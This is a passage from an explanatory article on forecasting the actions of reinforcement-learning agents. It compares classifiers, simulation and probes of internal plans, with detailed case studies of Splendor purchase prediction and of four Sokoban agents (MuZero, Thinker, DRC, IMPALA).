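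Giving a language model the record and asking for the next move is simpler, but it has worked less well. Language models predicted less accurately than the trained forecaster in the experiments of Shapira and colleagues, and less accurately than the programs in the table above. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that language models beat chance on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, but did worse on more complex tasks. Lengthening the record improved predictions only up to a point. All three studies tested language models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

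Lu and colleagues also noticed that scores depended on how answers were marked. GPT-3.5 scored 60% when a person judged whether its answers made sense, and 67% when they were automatically compared with the agent's real moves. The scores differed because the agent sometimes moved illogically.

A classifier takes very little effort to use once it is trained, but collecting the games to train it takes a lot. The game records also cover only the positions that the agent tends to reach. Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to predict how an agent will respond in a situation it normally avoids, which may be where someone most wants a forecast. One of the two Splendor forecasters that Damette and colleagues built is a classifier of this kind.

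### Running the agent forward

With a copy of the agent and the rules of the game, a forecaster can play out the future before it happens:

1. Apply the rules to the current position and the current action to get the next position.
2. Encode that position in exactly the form the agent normally receives.
3. Run the policy on it and note the most probable action.
4. Apply the rules to that action and repeat until the horizon.

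In the grid game, the rules put the agent on a2 after its current move. The forecaster then runs the policy three times:

| Agent's square | Up | Right | Other moves | Greedy action | Next square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | right | b2 |
| b2 | 55% | 40% | 5% | up | b3 |
| b3 | 3% | 90% | 7% | right | c3 |

The forecast is "right, up, right", and it is certain because a greedy policy and exact rules allow only one path. At b2, where both routes were equally good, the agent's slight preference for going up determined the move.

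If the agent sampled its moves instead, the forecaster could no longer be certain of this route but could still calculate its exact probability, which is 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.396, or about 40%.

A copy also lets the forecaster look for mistakes in situations that have never occurred. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team edited photographs of a workspace to add hazards, then ran a robot's policy forward from the edited scenes in a model that generates video. In one simulation, the robot was told to close a laptop and did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The robot did the same when the team set up the scene with real objects.

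That experiment used a world model because nobody can write down exact rules for how objects behave on a table. A world model learns from logged examples of how the environment responds to actions, so this version of the method needs those logs as well as the agent. The model must also generate everything the agent normally observes, which for the robot policies in *ProWorld* (2026) meant several camera views and the robot's joint positions.

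A small error in the world model can ruin a forecast. Suppose a world model for the grid game shows the wall at a3 as an empty square. The policy then sees an open path up from a2 and goes up. The forecast becomes "up, right, right" and is wrong from the first move, even though the copy of the agent is perfect. Chung and colleagues also warn that a poor model may produce positions unlike any the agent met in training, and that the agent's behaviour in them may have little to do with its behaviour in the real game.

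Robotics researchers have measured how good these simulations are, because they want to avoid thousands of slow physical trials. In *ProWorld*, simulated success rates correlated at 0.95 with real ones across three policies and four tasks. Google DeepMind's team checked its simulations against more than 1,600 real trials and found that they ranked policies accurately but underestimated success rates. The runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The models in *DreamTrue* (2026) overestimated success instead. A baseline model often showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. An improved model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

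These results are encouraging about averages, but they measure success rather than individual actions. Unlike errors in action forecasts, errors in different simulated trials can cancel out, so a simulation in which the robot fumbles the wrong object could still produce the right overall success rate.

Running the agent also takes time, and a forecast that arrives after the real move is useless. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in chess games between language models, which can last hours. While one player, GPT-5 set to reason at length, considered its move, a faster version of the same model guessed the move so that the opponent could start working on replies. With three guesses per turn, one matched the real move 54.7% of the time, and games took 19.5% less time on average. The faster version is only an approximate copy, so its forecasts lack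 the certainty an exact copy would give.

Simulation is also harder when the agent plans. If an agent looks five moves ahead each time it acts, simulating its next five moves means repeating that search at every step. Chung and colleagues point out that the last search then reaches about ten moves into the future, so the world model has to stay accurate for twice as long as the forecast.

### Reading the plan

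An agent that plans may already have worked out its later moves, so a forecaster can try to read them from the agent's internal state without simulating anything. This method requires the most access of the three, because the forecaster has to record what the agent computes between receiving a position and returning a move, not just the positions and moves themselves.

The procedure can be simple for a program that searches. MuZero, for example, learns its own model of a game and uses it to explore possible continuations before each move. It searches more among continuations that look promising, so Chung and colleagues take the line of play the search visited most often and give it to the forecaster as the plan.

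Many networks have no separate search, and if they plan at all, the plan is somewhere in their activations in an unknown form. Researchers then have to find it in stages:

- They record the network's activations during play, along with what the agent did later.
- They train a probe to predict the later behaviour from the activations, and test it on games that it has not seen.
- They change the activations that seem to hold the plan and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

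The last stage is important because a probe can find information that the agent never uses. Bush and colleagues followed this procedure with their Sokoban agent. They argue that the agent forms internal plans that predict the long-term effects of its actions and influence which actions it takes.

Suppose the network in the grid game marks each square on the agent's planned route with the planned exit direction. Before the agent leaves a1, a probe finds "right" at a2, "up" at b2 and "right" at b3. Following the marks gives "right, up, right", the same answer as the simulation. The forecaster used neither the board nor a copy of the policy, although training the probe required records.

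Suppose the probe had found "right" at b2 and "up" at c2. Even if this matched the agent's plan, the forecast would still have been wrong, because the agent computes its move again when it reaches b2 and goes up. Running the agent forward avoids this error by repeating the new computation. MuZero can also depart from its plan, since it searches again before every move.

The main reason to prefer plans is that they may stay accurate even when the model of the environment is bad. A simulation goes wrong as soon as it gives the policy a false position, but a search can settle on a sequence of moves without predicting every detail of the positions along the way. According to Chung and colleagues, a tree search only needs to estimate rewards and values well. They test this by deliberately making the world model worse in a comparison of four Sokoban agents. Reading an existing plan also takes little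 compute, because the agent has already done the planning.

A powerful probe that is given the grid's layout could find the shortest route itself, and we could then mistake that route for the agent's plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to limit this risk. Its decoder must predict all the steps of a language agent's plan at once, so it cannot use its predictions of earlier steps to work out later ones. The score is the share of episodes in which the first N predicted actions are all correct.

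The information may also be visible in the input. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes an experiment meant to search inside language models for the end state of a path they had decided against. A check before the main experiment showed that in all 300 pilot cases this state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A reader with no access to the model could have found it by picking the smallest number, so the researchers chose a different target.

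### Where the methods disagree

Running a copy of a greedy agent is a better way to predict its next move than learning from records of its play. For later moves, which method is better depends on whether a forecaster can simulate the environment better than a classifier can learn its effects, and that isn't obvious in a game with hidden cards and an opponent. Access to the agent can also improve the records used for training. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained a forecaster to predict the behavior of language models that reason at length, for example how consistent they would be if run again, and obtained the correct answers for training by querying the model itself. The forecaster beat probes that read a single location in the network, but its success depended on starting from a copy of the model's own weights.

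The value of inner states is disputed for a more basic reason. If an agent has no memory and makes no random choices, its weights and the current observation determine everything it computes. Given enough records of that agent, an ideal forecaster could therefore learn from the board anything the agent's activations reveal about its future moves. The activations can only make that information easier to extract, though this may still be a large advantage for a real forecaster with a few thousand examples. The argument does not apply to an agent with memory.

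An agent may not follow a plan even if we have read the plan accurately. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), researchers replaced one plan with another in the context of a language agent doing simulated household tasks. The effect on the agent's activations was about four times smaller at the second action after the swap than at the first. The experiment measured activations, not actions, and a game-playing network may hold its plans differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a plan found now will still guide the agent several moves later.

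The methods also differ in how far ahead they can predict. An exact simulation of the grid game is as accurate after 100 moves as after three, while a simulation with a learned model accumulates errors at every step. A plan predicts moves only as far ahead as the agent has planned. Scoring can hide these limits. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), language agents had to predict a partner's next action, usually while the partner was still completing another one. One scoring rule accepted either action as correct, and a stricter one accepted only the next action. Under the looser rule, an agent could score well by describing what its partner was already doing.

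The last disagreement is about whether a correct forecast explains anything. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only one work that explained an agent's choice by showing the actions that could follow it. Researchers more often describe the states or rewards the agent expects. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), for instance, breaks an action's value down into the outcome expected at each future step, so a person can see when each result should arrive.

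A forecaster that writes short programs at least produces something a person can read, unlike the exact simulation of the grid game. The simulation returns the right three moves, but a person can't tell from them whether the agent went up at b2 because it always prefers going up when two routes are equal or because of something peculiar to this board. Someone who knew the reason could predict the agent's route on another grid without running the agent.

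## A Splendor agent's next purchase: a trained classifier against a game tree

Damette and colleagues worked with SplendIA, a web application that students built so that people could play Splendor against a PPO agent. They planned to turn this opponent into a partner. On each turn the agent would propose its favourite actions and the human would choose one. Each proposal would have the form

$$(a_i, v_i, e_i)$$

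where $a_i$ is an action, $v_i$ is the agent's estimate of its value and $e_i$ is an explanation. For the explanation, the researchers chose the next card that the agent would go on to buy. If the agent proposed taking a red, a green and a blue gem, the human would also see which card the gems were for, and could reject the proposal if that card looked like a poor buy.

Forecasting an agent's next purchase is a way to predict its strategy without predicting every move. An agent can collect the same gems in several orders before it buys the same card, and the forecast ignores those differences. The forecast's horizon varies, since the next purchase may be one turn away or four. The forecast also misses important moves that are not purchases, such as reserving a card just to keep it from an opponent. In 2020, Bravi and colleagues divided Splendor play into 18 types of event, including reserving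 a card and receiving a noble, and a forecaster could predict the next occurrence of any of these.

Earlier work also explained actions by where they lead. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) argues that most explanations of reinforcement learning agents identify what in the current situation drives an action but leave out what the agent expects the action to achieve. It cites the psychologist Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. Its method uses what the agent learned in training to recover the events it expects. Damette's group instead tried to predict what the agent would do, which can differ from what it was aiming for.

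### Labelling the games backwards

Damette and colleagues generated the data by stopping the agent's training, making it greedy and having it play against a program that moved at random. They recorded the board on every turn and marked each purchase. They then worked backwards through each game and labelled every board with the next card the agent bought.

The table shows the labels for an invented stretch of play. Positions 0 to 11 are the face-up cards, and positions 12 to 14 are the agent's reserved cards.

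| Turn | Agent's action | Label by position | Label by card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes three gems | 3 | Card 17 |
| 2 | Takes three gems | 3 | Card 17 |
| 3 | Buys card 17 from position 3 | 3 | Card 17 |
| 4 | Takes three gems | 12 | Card 23 |
| 5 | Reserves card 23 from position 1 | 12 | Card 23 |
| 6 | Buys card 23 from its reserve | 12 | Card 23 |

The labelling is simple if the program works backwards through each game. When it reaches a purchase, it labels each earlier board with that purchase until it reaches another one. Nobody has to study the games to decide what the agent was planning.

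On turn 4, card 23 is still at position 1, but its position label is already 12, because the card will be there when the agent buys it. Labeling by card avoids this complication. Damette's group tried both and hoped that naming the card would make the models more precise, although it raised the number of possible answers from 15 to 90.

The labels record the agent's purchases, which are not always what it was working towards. If the agent collects gems for card 17 but the opponent takes it first, every board in that cycle is labelled with whatever the agent buys instead. Some cases are easy because the agent makes the labelled purchase on that very move, as on turn 3.

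### How the game tree works

One of Damette and colleagues' two forecasters is a game tree, a branching map of possible continuations, which forecasts by running the agent forward. They call it a decision tree, a term that in machine learning usually means a classifier that learns a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, but their tree learns nothing from data.

The current board is at the root. From there the program alternates between the agent and its opponent, lists the legal moves at each board and creates the board that each move would lead to. The root has a probability of 1, which the program passes down the tree:

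- On the agent's turn, the move to which the PPO network gives the highest probability keeps all of the board's probability, and the other moves get zero.
- On the opponent's turn, all legal moves get equal shares.
- At the bottom of the tree, the program adds up the probabilities of all the endings that have the same purchase.

The forecast probability of buying card c from board s is therefore

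$$\hat P(c\mid s)=\sum_{\ell\,:\,\mathrm{buy}(\ell)=c}\;\prod_{j}\frac{1}{n_j(\ell)}$$

The sum is over the paths ℓ on which the agent always makes its preferred move and ends up buying c. $n_j(\ell)$ is the number of legal moves the opponent has on its j-th turn along ℓ.

Suppose the network gives 60% to taking three gems, 30% to buying a cheap card and 10% to everything else. A greedy agent takes the gems, so that move keeps the full probability of 1. To keep the example small, suppose the opponent then has only four legal moves:

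| Opponent's move | Probability | Agent's next move |
|---|---|---|
| Takes three gems | 25% | Buys card 17 from position 3 |
| Takes two gems | 25% | Buys card 17 from position 3 |
| Buys card 17 | 25% | Buys its replacement, card 22, from position 3 |
| Reserves card 17 | 25% | Cannot afford the replacement, so buys card 8 from position 1 |

Adding up by position gives 75% for position 3 and 25% for position 1. Adding up by card gives 50% for card 17 and 25% each for cards 22 and 8.

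The 25% for card 22 is hardly a forecast, because the replacement comes from a face-down deck. Bravi and colleagues write that the deck of cheapest cards has 40 cards, of which four start face up, so the first replacement could be any of the other 36. Damette and colleagues do not say how their program chose replacements. If it copied the real deck's order, the tree contained information that no player has. If it reshuffled the deck, each new card in the tree was a guess.

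A forecast that names a position instead of a card can be correct and still mislead the human. Suppose card 17 is in position 3, and the program predicts that the agent will buy from position 3. If the opponent buys card 17 and the agent then buys the card that replaced it, the forecast counts as correct, but a human who had looked at position 3 when the forecast was made would have thought the agent wanted card 17.

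Tree depth counts moves by both players, so depth 1 covers the agent's immediate move, depth 3 its second and depth 5 its third. At the start of a two-player game there are 30 legal moves: ten ways to take three gems of different colours, five ways to take a pair and fifteen ways to reserve a card. At 30 moves per turn, a full tree of depth 5 has 24.3 million endings. The fast Splendor engine that Bravi and colleagues built simulates 1.74 million positions a second, so it would need about 14 seconds to generate them, before running the agent's network on any.

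Damette's group found their tree computationally heavy beyond the short term, but most of this computation is avoidable. Moves the agent rejects have zero probability, so they can't affect the forecast. A program that dropped them would branch only on the opponent's moves, leaving 30 × 30 = 900 endings at depth 5 and 27,000 at depth 7.

### The tree's accuracy

Damette and colleagues measured the tree's top-k accuracy for several values of k. At depth 1, accuracy was close to 100% for both positions and cards, which they expected because the tree reproduces the agent's own choice at that depth. They describe its accuracy on positions at depths 3 and 5 as "particularly satisfying" and consider the tree a valid way to forecast purchases over the next one or two turns. When the tree had to predict the card instead of its position, its accuracy beyond depth 1 dropped so far that they judged it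 too unreliable for practical use.

The larger number of possible cards, which the researchers give as the reason for this drop, can't be the whole explanation. The tree finds a purchase and looks up which card is in that position, rather than choosing from a list of 90 cards. For a card already on the table, the predicted position and card should therefore usually be right or wrong together. The random opponent rarely interferes, since only one of its 30 opening moves reserves any given card.

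The way the program adds up purchases may be part of the explanation. The researchers say they summed the actions at the ends of the tree, but they do not mention stopping each path at the agent's first purchase. Suppose the agent buys card 17 now and buys its replacement from the same position on its next turn. A tree that counts only the last move would get the position right and the card wrong. If this happened often, the tree predicted positions well partly because the agent kept buying from the same places. A forecaster that always predicts the position the agent buys from most often would have tested this, but the study does not include one.

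The scoring rule also favours the tree, because the researchers left out positions where the player could not buy a card. Suppose the tree finds a purchase in 30 of 100 positions and predicts the right card in 24 of them. Its accuracy is 80% under this rule, but it has made a correct prediction in only 24% of all positions. Making no prediction is reasonable when no purchase is near, and a human partner might prefer that to a guess. But the classifier has to predict a card for every board, including boards several turns before a purchase, so its accuracy is not directly comparable with the tree's.

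The choice of opponent also helped the tree, which assumes that the opponent moves at random, as it did in these games. A human opponent would want many of the same cards as the agent and would take them more often than a random opponent does. The tree would then give too little weight to the opponent moves that force the agent to change its plans.

### Training the classifier

The other forecaster is a neural network that receives the same 88 numbers as the agent and returns a probability for each of the 90 cards. Damette and colleagues first gave it the agent's architecture, expecting two networks with the same layers and inputs to behave similarly. They abandoned this because predicting a purchase is a different task from choosing a move. The final network has two hidden layers of 32 units each and about 6,900 weights.

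They trained the network on 500 games at a time and tested it on a fixed set of 100 others. Games averaged 60 actions, so this was roughly 30,000 boards for training and 6,000 for testing. To keep the network from memorizing particular games, they generated 500 new training games after every 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. Training lasted 1,500 epochs, so the network saw 50 sets of games, or 25,000 games and about 1.5 million boards. Collecting this many games was practical only because the researchers owned the agent and could make it play as much as they liked.

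The classifier named the right card 16% of the time on the test games, and its accuracy was still rising when training stopped. The researchers note that this already matched the tree, but do not say at which depth. The comparison implies that the tree's accuracy at naming cards had fallen to around 16%.

They also conclude that the classifier is more consistent than the tree over the long term. It has a practical advantage there, because a forecast takes the same amount of computation however far away the purchase is. But they don't report the classifier's accuracy separately for boards one, two or five turns before a purchase, so the study doesn't show how quickly its forecasts get worse for purchases further away.

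### How good is 16%?

Guessing at random among the 90 cards would be right 1.1% of the time, so the classifier was about 14 times as accurate as chance. For the 15 positions, random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

However, chance is a very weak baseline here, because the agent can only buy one of the 15 cards on the table or in its reserve. If the next purchase is already on the table, picking one of the twelve face-up cards at random succeeds 8% of the time. Early in the game, the agent can rarely buy anything but the cheapest level of card. If the next purchase is one of the four face-up cards at that level, picking one of them at random succeeds 25% of the time. This simple rule might therefore beat the classifier in the opening.

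Earlier work on the strategy game StarCraft shows how much the choice of baseline matters. *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (Justesen and Risi, 2017) trains a network to predict the next unit, building, technology or upgrade that a skilled human player will produce. Like a purchase in Splendor, each of these is a strategic step that stands for many smaller actions. The network chose the right one of 58 options 45% of the time. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time, but players build worker units called probes so often that always answering "probe" is right 26% of the time.

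In the thesis *Learning-Based Decision Making in a Competitive Card Game*, Loós (2026) found an even smaller margin after training networks to predict the next action of a tournament-winning program in Scripts of Tribute, a two-player card game with hidden cards and shuffled decks. The best networks were right about 59% of the time, compared with 44% for always picking the legal action that the program chose most often and 29% for picking a legal action at random.

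| | Splendor | StarCraft | Scripts of Tribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Next card bought | Next item produced | Next action |
| Possible answers | 90 | 58 | 106 |
| Numbers in the input | 88 | 210 | 2,840 |
| Recorded positions | About 1.5 million | 789,571 | 673,619 |
| Accuracy | 16% | 45% | 59% |
| Accuracy of random guesses | 1% | 2% | 29% (legal actions only) |
| Accuracy of the most frequent answer | Not reported | 26% | 44% (legal actions only) |

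The Splendor task is probably harder than the other two, since the next purchase may be several turns away. The low score probably isn't due to a lack of data, because the Splendor classifier trained on more positions than either of the other networks. Loós also found that accuracy in Scripts of Tribute barely changed between 4,000 and 6,400 games.

A more likely reason is that the classifier had barely begun to train. A network adjusts its weights once per batch of data, and Damette and colleagues put all 500 training games in a single batch. The weights therefore changed only once per epoch, or about 1,500 times in all. Justesen and Risi used batches of 100 positions, so their network's weights changed about 6,300 times in each of its 50 epochs, or more than 300,000 times in all. Smaller batches might have improved the Splendor classifier considerably without more games.

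The input may have been another obstacle. Describing a Splendor card takes about seven numbers: its price in each of five colours, the colour of its bonus and its points. Twelve cards would take up 84 of the input's 88 numbers, leaving four for the gems, the nobles, the reserved cards and both players' possessions. The encoding must compress the cards somehow, which could make them hard for a small network to tell apart.

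The Scripts of Tribute experiments suggest a better design. In that game, as in Splendor, the program's actions refer to positions on the table. When Loós sorted the cards in the input without changing the actions to match, the positions in the two no longer corresponded, and accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, to 51.6%. He then built a network that scores each available card by what it does. This network was as accurate as the original and did not depend on card order. A Splendor forecaster of this kind would choose among at most 15 available cards instead of 90, and what it learned about one card could help it with similar ones. The only purchases it could not predict would be those of cards not yet revealed.

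Using the game's history as well as the current position has also helped in StarCraft. *Leveraging Transformers for StarCraft Macromanagement Prediction* (2021) attributes the 2017 network's errors partly to lacking sequential information, and reports 74.9% accuracy for a newer network in one type of match. That result comes from StarCraft II and a different set of games, so it doesn't show how much the history contributed. Human players remember their plans, so their earlier moves can help a forecaster. A greedy Splendor agent with no memory chooses from the current board alone, so its earlier moves would help much less.

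Despite these problems, the study shows that a copy of the agent and the game can forecast where the agent will buy its next card, at least a turn or two ahead and against a random opponent. It also shows that a small network can learn something about the next purchase from recorded games alone. But the two methods had to predict different positions, and one had not finished training, so we can't tell from the results which is better.

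### From forecasts to explanations

The experiments covered only part of what the planned partnership would need. The human would see several proposed actions, each with the purchase it would lead to, and could compare them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes similar comparisons, in explanations of why an agent chose action a and not action b. But the agent played its first choice in all the recorded games, so the recordings don't show which purchases its other options would have led to.

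The tree can also predict the purchase that would follow each of the other proposals if the program makes the proposed move before running the agent forward. The classifier receives only a board, so it would predict the same card for every proposal. Someone could instead give it the board that each proposal leads to, but its predictions might be worse because its training games contain few boards that follow from the agent's second or third choice.

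Damette and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts helped anyone play. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a related study, *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, in Overcooked, a video game in which two players must prepare and serve soup in a shared kitchen without getting in each other's way. They trained a network on an agent's recorded games to predict its next few moves, which they showed as arrows on the screen. Human players and their AI partners scored better with the arrows, and the players reported understanding the game better. The training games paired the agent with itself and with partners of several skill levels, which prepared the network for human partners better than games with a random player would.

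Those arrows showed individual moves. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested announcements of subtasks, which are closer to a forecast of the next purchase. An Overcooked agent announced its current subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, in text or aloud. Among 38 participants, those who received no announcements averaged 125 points and those who did averaged 114. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect a medium-sized effect in either direction.

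The Overcooked agent reconsidered its subtask at every step and sometimes switched after announcing one, so its actions no longer matched its stated intentions. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect this made the agent seem less trustworthy. A Splendor partner could have the same problem, because a new card on the table can change the agent's next purchase even if the forecast was right when the human saw it.

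## Does the agent's inner computation say more than the board? Four Sokoban agents compared

Neither of the Splendor forecasters used what the agent computed while choosing its move. Chung and colleagues tested whether access to that computation improves forecasts. They trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban, then predicted each agent's behaviour with and without access to its inner state. They also predicted the behaviour of two of the agents by simulation, then repeated the tests with world models they had deliberately made worse.

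### From a built-in search to none

Chung and colleagues define planning as using a simulator or a world model to inform the choice of an action, and they divide agents into three types:

- An *explicit planning* agent has a world model and tries out moves in it before acting.
- An *implicit planning* agent has no world model or search procedure, but it behaves as if it planned. For example, it solves more puzzles when it has extra time to compute.
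- A *non-planning* agent has no world model or search procedure and shows no such behaviour.

They expected explicit plans to be the most useful for forecasting, because a person can read them, and a non-planning agent's activations to be the least useful, because these might be just a compact version of the board.

MuZero and Thinker are the explicit planners. MuZero uses a handwritten search procedure and makes the move that the search has visited most. In this experiment it ran 100 simulations before each move, where each visit to a position in the search tree counts as one simulation.

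Thinker has to learn how to search. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, gave an agent a world model and let it take 19 imagined steps before each real one. At each imagined step, the agent picks a move to try and decides whether to go back to the real position afterwards. After five imagined moves in a row, it has to go back. The only rewards are those of the real game, so the agent learns to search in whatever way helps it win. Each imagined line of n moves has a return

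$$g=\hat r_1+\gamma\hat r_2+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\hat r_n+\gamma^{n}\hat v_n$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the reward the model predicts for the k-th move, $\hat v_n$ is the predicted value of the last position, and γ is the discount factor, 0.97 in Sokoban. If a line pushes a box onto a target on its third move and ends in a position worth 5, its return is about 5.48. A *tree representation* of about 80 numbers sums up the search, including how often the agent tried each first move and the average and best returns that followed. In one level, the agent imagined four lines that pushed different boxes towards targets, then followed the third for its next five real moves. It also learned to abandon a line once a push had made the puzzle unsolvable.

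DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, is the implicit planner. *An investigation of model-free planning* introduced it with no built-in planning algorithm and relied on ordinary reinforcement learning to discover one. The network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times per move, feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom one. This gives it the equivalent of nine layers of computation in sequence (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024).

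The non-planning agent is named after IMPALA, a fast actor-critic training method. The name is a little misleading, because Chung, Anokhin and Krueger trained Thinker with IMPALA too. This fourth agent differs from the others in its network, which processes the board once per move and has no search. Chung and colleagues also removed the memory component that IMPALA's designers included.

| Agent | Type | How it chooses a move | Inner state given to the forecaster |
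|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit planning | Hand-written search in a world model | The line of play it visited most |
| Thinker | Explicit planning | Learned search in a world model | All imagined lines and the tree representation |
| DRC | Implicit planning | Recurrent network, three passes per move | The hidden state at every pass |
| IMPALA | Non-planning | Convolutional network, one pass per move | The last convolutional layer |

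A single line was enough for MuZero because the agent chooses moves by visit count. With Thinker, it is generally unclear beforehand which imagined line the agent will follow, so the forecaster received them all. For IMPALA, Chung and colleagues wanted a layer that had finished processing the board but still held more than the current move and its value.

Chung and colleagues trained every agent for 25 million steps, but the agents differed in skill. In earlier experiments by Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, Thinker solved 88% of levels after 20 million steps and DRC solved 80%, while the other agents, including MuZero and IMPALA, each solved at most 21%. MuZero played better in the later study because it used Thinker's type of world model.

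### The task and the forecaster

Chung and colleagues scored forecasts of the agent's next five moves by exact match. For the event forecast, they painted a random empty square blue and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The blue square did not affect the game or the reward.

Each forecaster was trained on up to 50,000 recorded steps and tested on 10,000 steps from levels it had not seen. A baseline forecaster received only the board and the agent's current action. The others also received the agent's inner state, so they could still use the board if the inner state didn't help.

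A convolutional network first compressed each board or hidden state into 128 numbers. MuZero's forecaster received a sequence of six items, the current board followed by the five boards in its plan, each with its action. DRC's received five: the board, the hidden state before the first pass, and the hidden state after each of the three passes. IMPALA's received two. A three-layer transformer, a type of network that relates the items in a sequence to one another, produced the probabilities of the next five moves or of the event.

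### Plans helped much more than activations

With forecasters trained on 50,000 steps, MuZero's plan raised exact-match accuracy from 40% to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, which suggests that a plan can be readable even if the agent learned its own way of searching. Both agents' plans also made event forecasts considerably more accurate.

MuZero's plan probably contained no information that the board lacked. But a forecaster with only the board would have to learn from 50,000 examples to predict the result of a search with 100 simulations. Giving the forecaster the plan added 47 percentage points because MuZero had already run that search.

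The forecaster sees the board as well as MuZero's plan and can learn when MuZero is likely to depart from that plan, so its 87% accuracy is not the rate at which MuZero follows its plans. Chung and colleagues do not report how accurate a forecaster would be if it only copied the plan, so we can't tell how much the forecaster's training contributed.

For DRC and IMPALA, the inner state improved action forecasts but not event forecasts. The paper describes the gain as moderate for both agents, but Chung and colleagues' slides describe it as moderate for DRC and minimal for IMPALA. The order in the slides matches their prediction that more planning makes the inner state more useful. The paper states exact accuracies only for MuZero and shows the others in graphs. It also describes its error bars in three different ways (the standard deviation across three forecasters, two standard errors across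 nine runs, and one standard deviation), so it is hard to judge whether the difference between DRC and IMPALA is real.

### A stored plan or a more convenient board?

Chung and colleagues give two possible explanations for the moderate gains. The network may have already computed some of its later moves and stored them in its activations. Or the activations may just represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from. To play Sokoban well, a network has to compute facts such as which squares it can reach and which boxes are stuck. A forecaster that receives these facts doesn't need to learn to derive them, so the activations could help even if the network has not planned beyond its current move.

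IMPALA had no memory, so any gain must have come from how it processed the current board. DRC's hidden state also contains information about earlier boards. If DRC has started along one of two equally good routes, its hidden state might show which one it is following even when the current board does not.

Chung and colleagues left the question open because answering it would require studying the networks' internal circuits. But they had trained three agents of each kind, so a simpler experiment could have helped. They could have shown the same boards to two DRC agents and used the second agent's hidden state to forecast the first agent's moves. It should work about as well as the first agent's own if the hidden states hold a convenient description of the board, but much less well if they hold a plan, at least in positions where the two agents would take different routes.

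In the closest follow-up, Bush and colleagues used linear probes to predict a DRC agent's action one to ten steps ahead. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can do little calculation of its own. Probes given the agent's activations were only slightly more accurate than probes given the board. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent does not store its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right".

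A small gain doesn't rule out that the agent represents its plan in another form. Other probes by Bush and colleagues, and the reverse engineering in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), have since shown that DRC agents do represent their future moves. Bush and colleagues found that the plan is represented square by square across the board. They explain that a probe can't directly decode the next moves from this representation because it is usually unclear which of the planned paths the agent will take. Chung and colleagues' transformer could in principle have predicted the path, but only from the 128 numbers left after the encoder compressed each hidden state.

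Their DRC agent may also have planned less than the one Bush and colleagues studied, which trained for ten times as long. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that the benefit of extra thinking time emerges within the first 70 million steps of training. Their agent stopped at 25 million, so it may not have fully developed this benefit.

### Why knowing the network's activations did not help with the blue square

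The blue square never affects the reward, so Chung and colleagues suggest that DRC and IMPALA may leave it out of their inner representations. This explanation is incomplete because the forecaster also received the board, which showed the blue square. If the forecaster could decode DRC's route from the hidden state, it would only need to check whether the route crossed that square. So it either could not decode enough of the route or failed to combine it with the board.

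In an additional test with IMPALA, the forecaster predicted events slightly better when it received activations from three blocks of layers instead of only the last. Chung and colleagues think this is because the earlier layers still encoded the blue square. The forecaster already had the square's position from the board, so the improvement may have come from receiving it together with the other features that IMPALA had extracted.

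MuZero and Thinker had an advantage in this test because Chung and colleagues trained these agents' world models to reproduce everything visible on the board, including features irrelevant to the reward. The blue square therefore appeared in the boards these models predicted, and the forecaster could detect the agent standing on it. DRC and IMPALA had no such training, so the event results partly reflect what each network was trained to represent, as well as whether it planned.

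Chung and colleagues regard this as an advantage of explicit planning. If a reward function omits something people care about, an agent trained only on that reward may learn to ignore it. The designers of a world model can make sure the model still represents it.

### Simulation worked best with an accurate world model

For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also trained a world model alongside each agent. The agent never used it to choose moves. To make a forecast, they ran the agent in the model for five steps and gave the forecaster this simulated play along with the current board.

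These forecasts of actions and events were more accurate than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. The world model's predictions were slightly blurred but otherwise close to perfect, so the agents behaved in it almost exactly as they did in the real game.

For DRC and IMPALA, the comparison is fair because both methods were used on the same agents, and simulation clearly did better than reading activations. The comparison with reading plans is less direct because it involves different agents. Chung and colleagues did not simulate MuZero or Thinker, partly because these agents already produce imagined play and partly because the world model would have had to predict ten steps instead of five. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether simulating MuZero would be more accurate than reading its plan. It probably would be with a nearly perfect world model, since the simulation would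 repeat each of MuZero's later searches.

In their slides, Chung and colleagues compare reading an agent's inner state to observing an animal's brain activity, and simulation to placing the animal in an artificial copy of its surroundings. They conjecture that reading the inner state will usually be more accurate than simulation unless the simulated environment is very close to the real one.

### Three ways to make the world model worse

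They tested this by making the environment harder to model in three ways:

| Setting | What changed | What went wrong in the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | The channels in the model's recurrent block fell from 128 to 32 | The agent pushed a box through a wall, and the blue square disappeared |
| Random pauses | The game replaced 25% of the agent's actions with no move | The agent gradually faded from the image |
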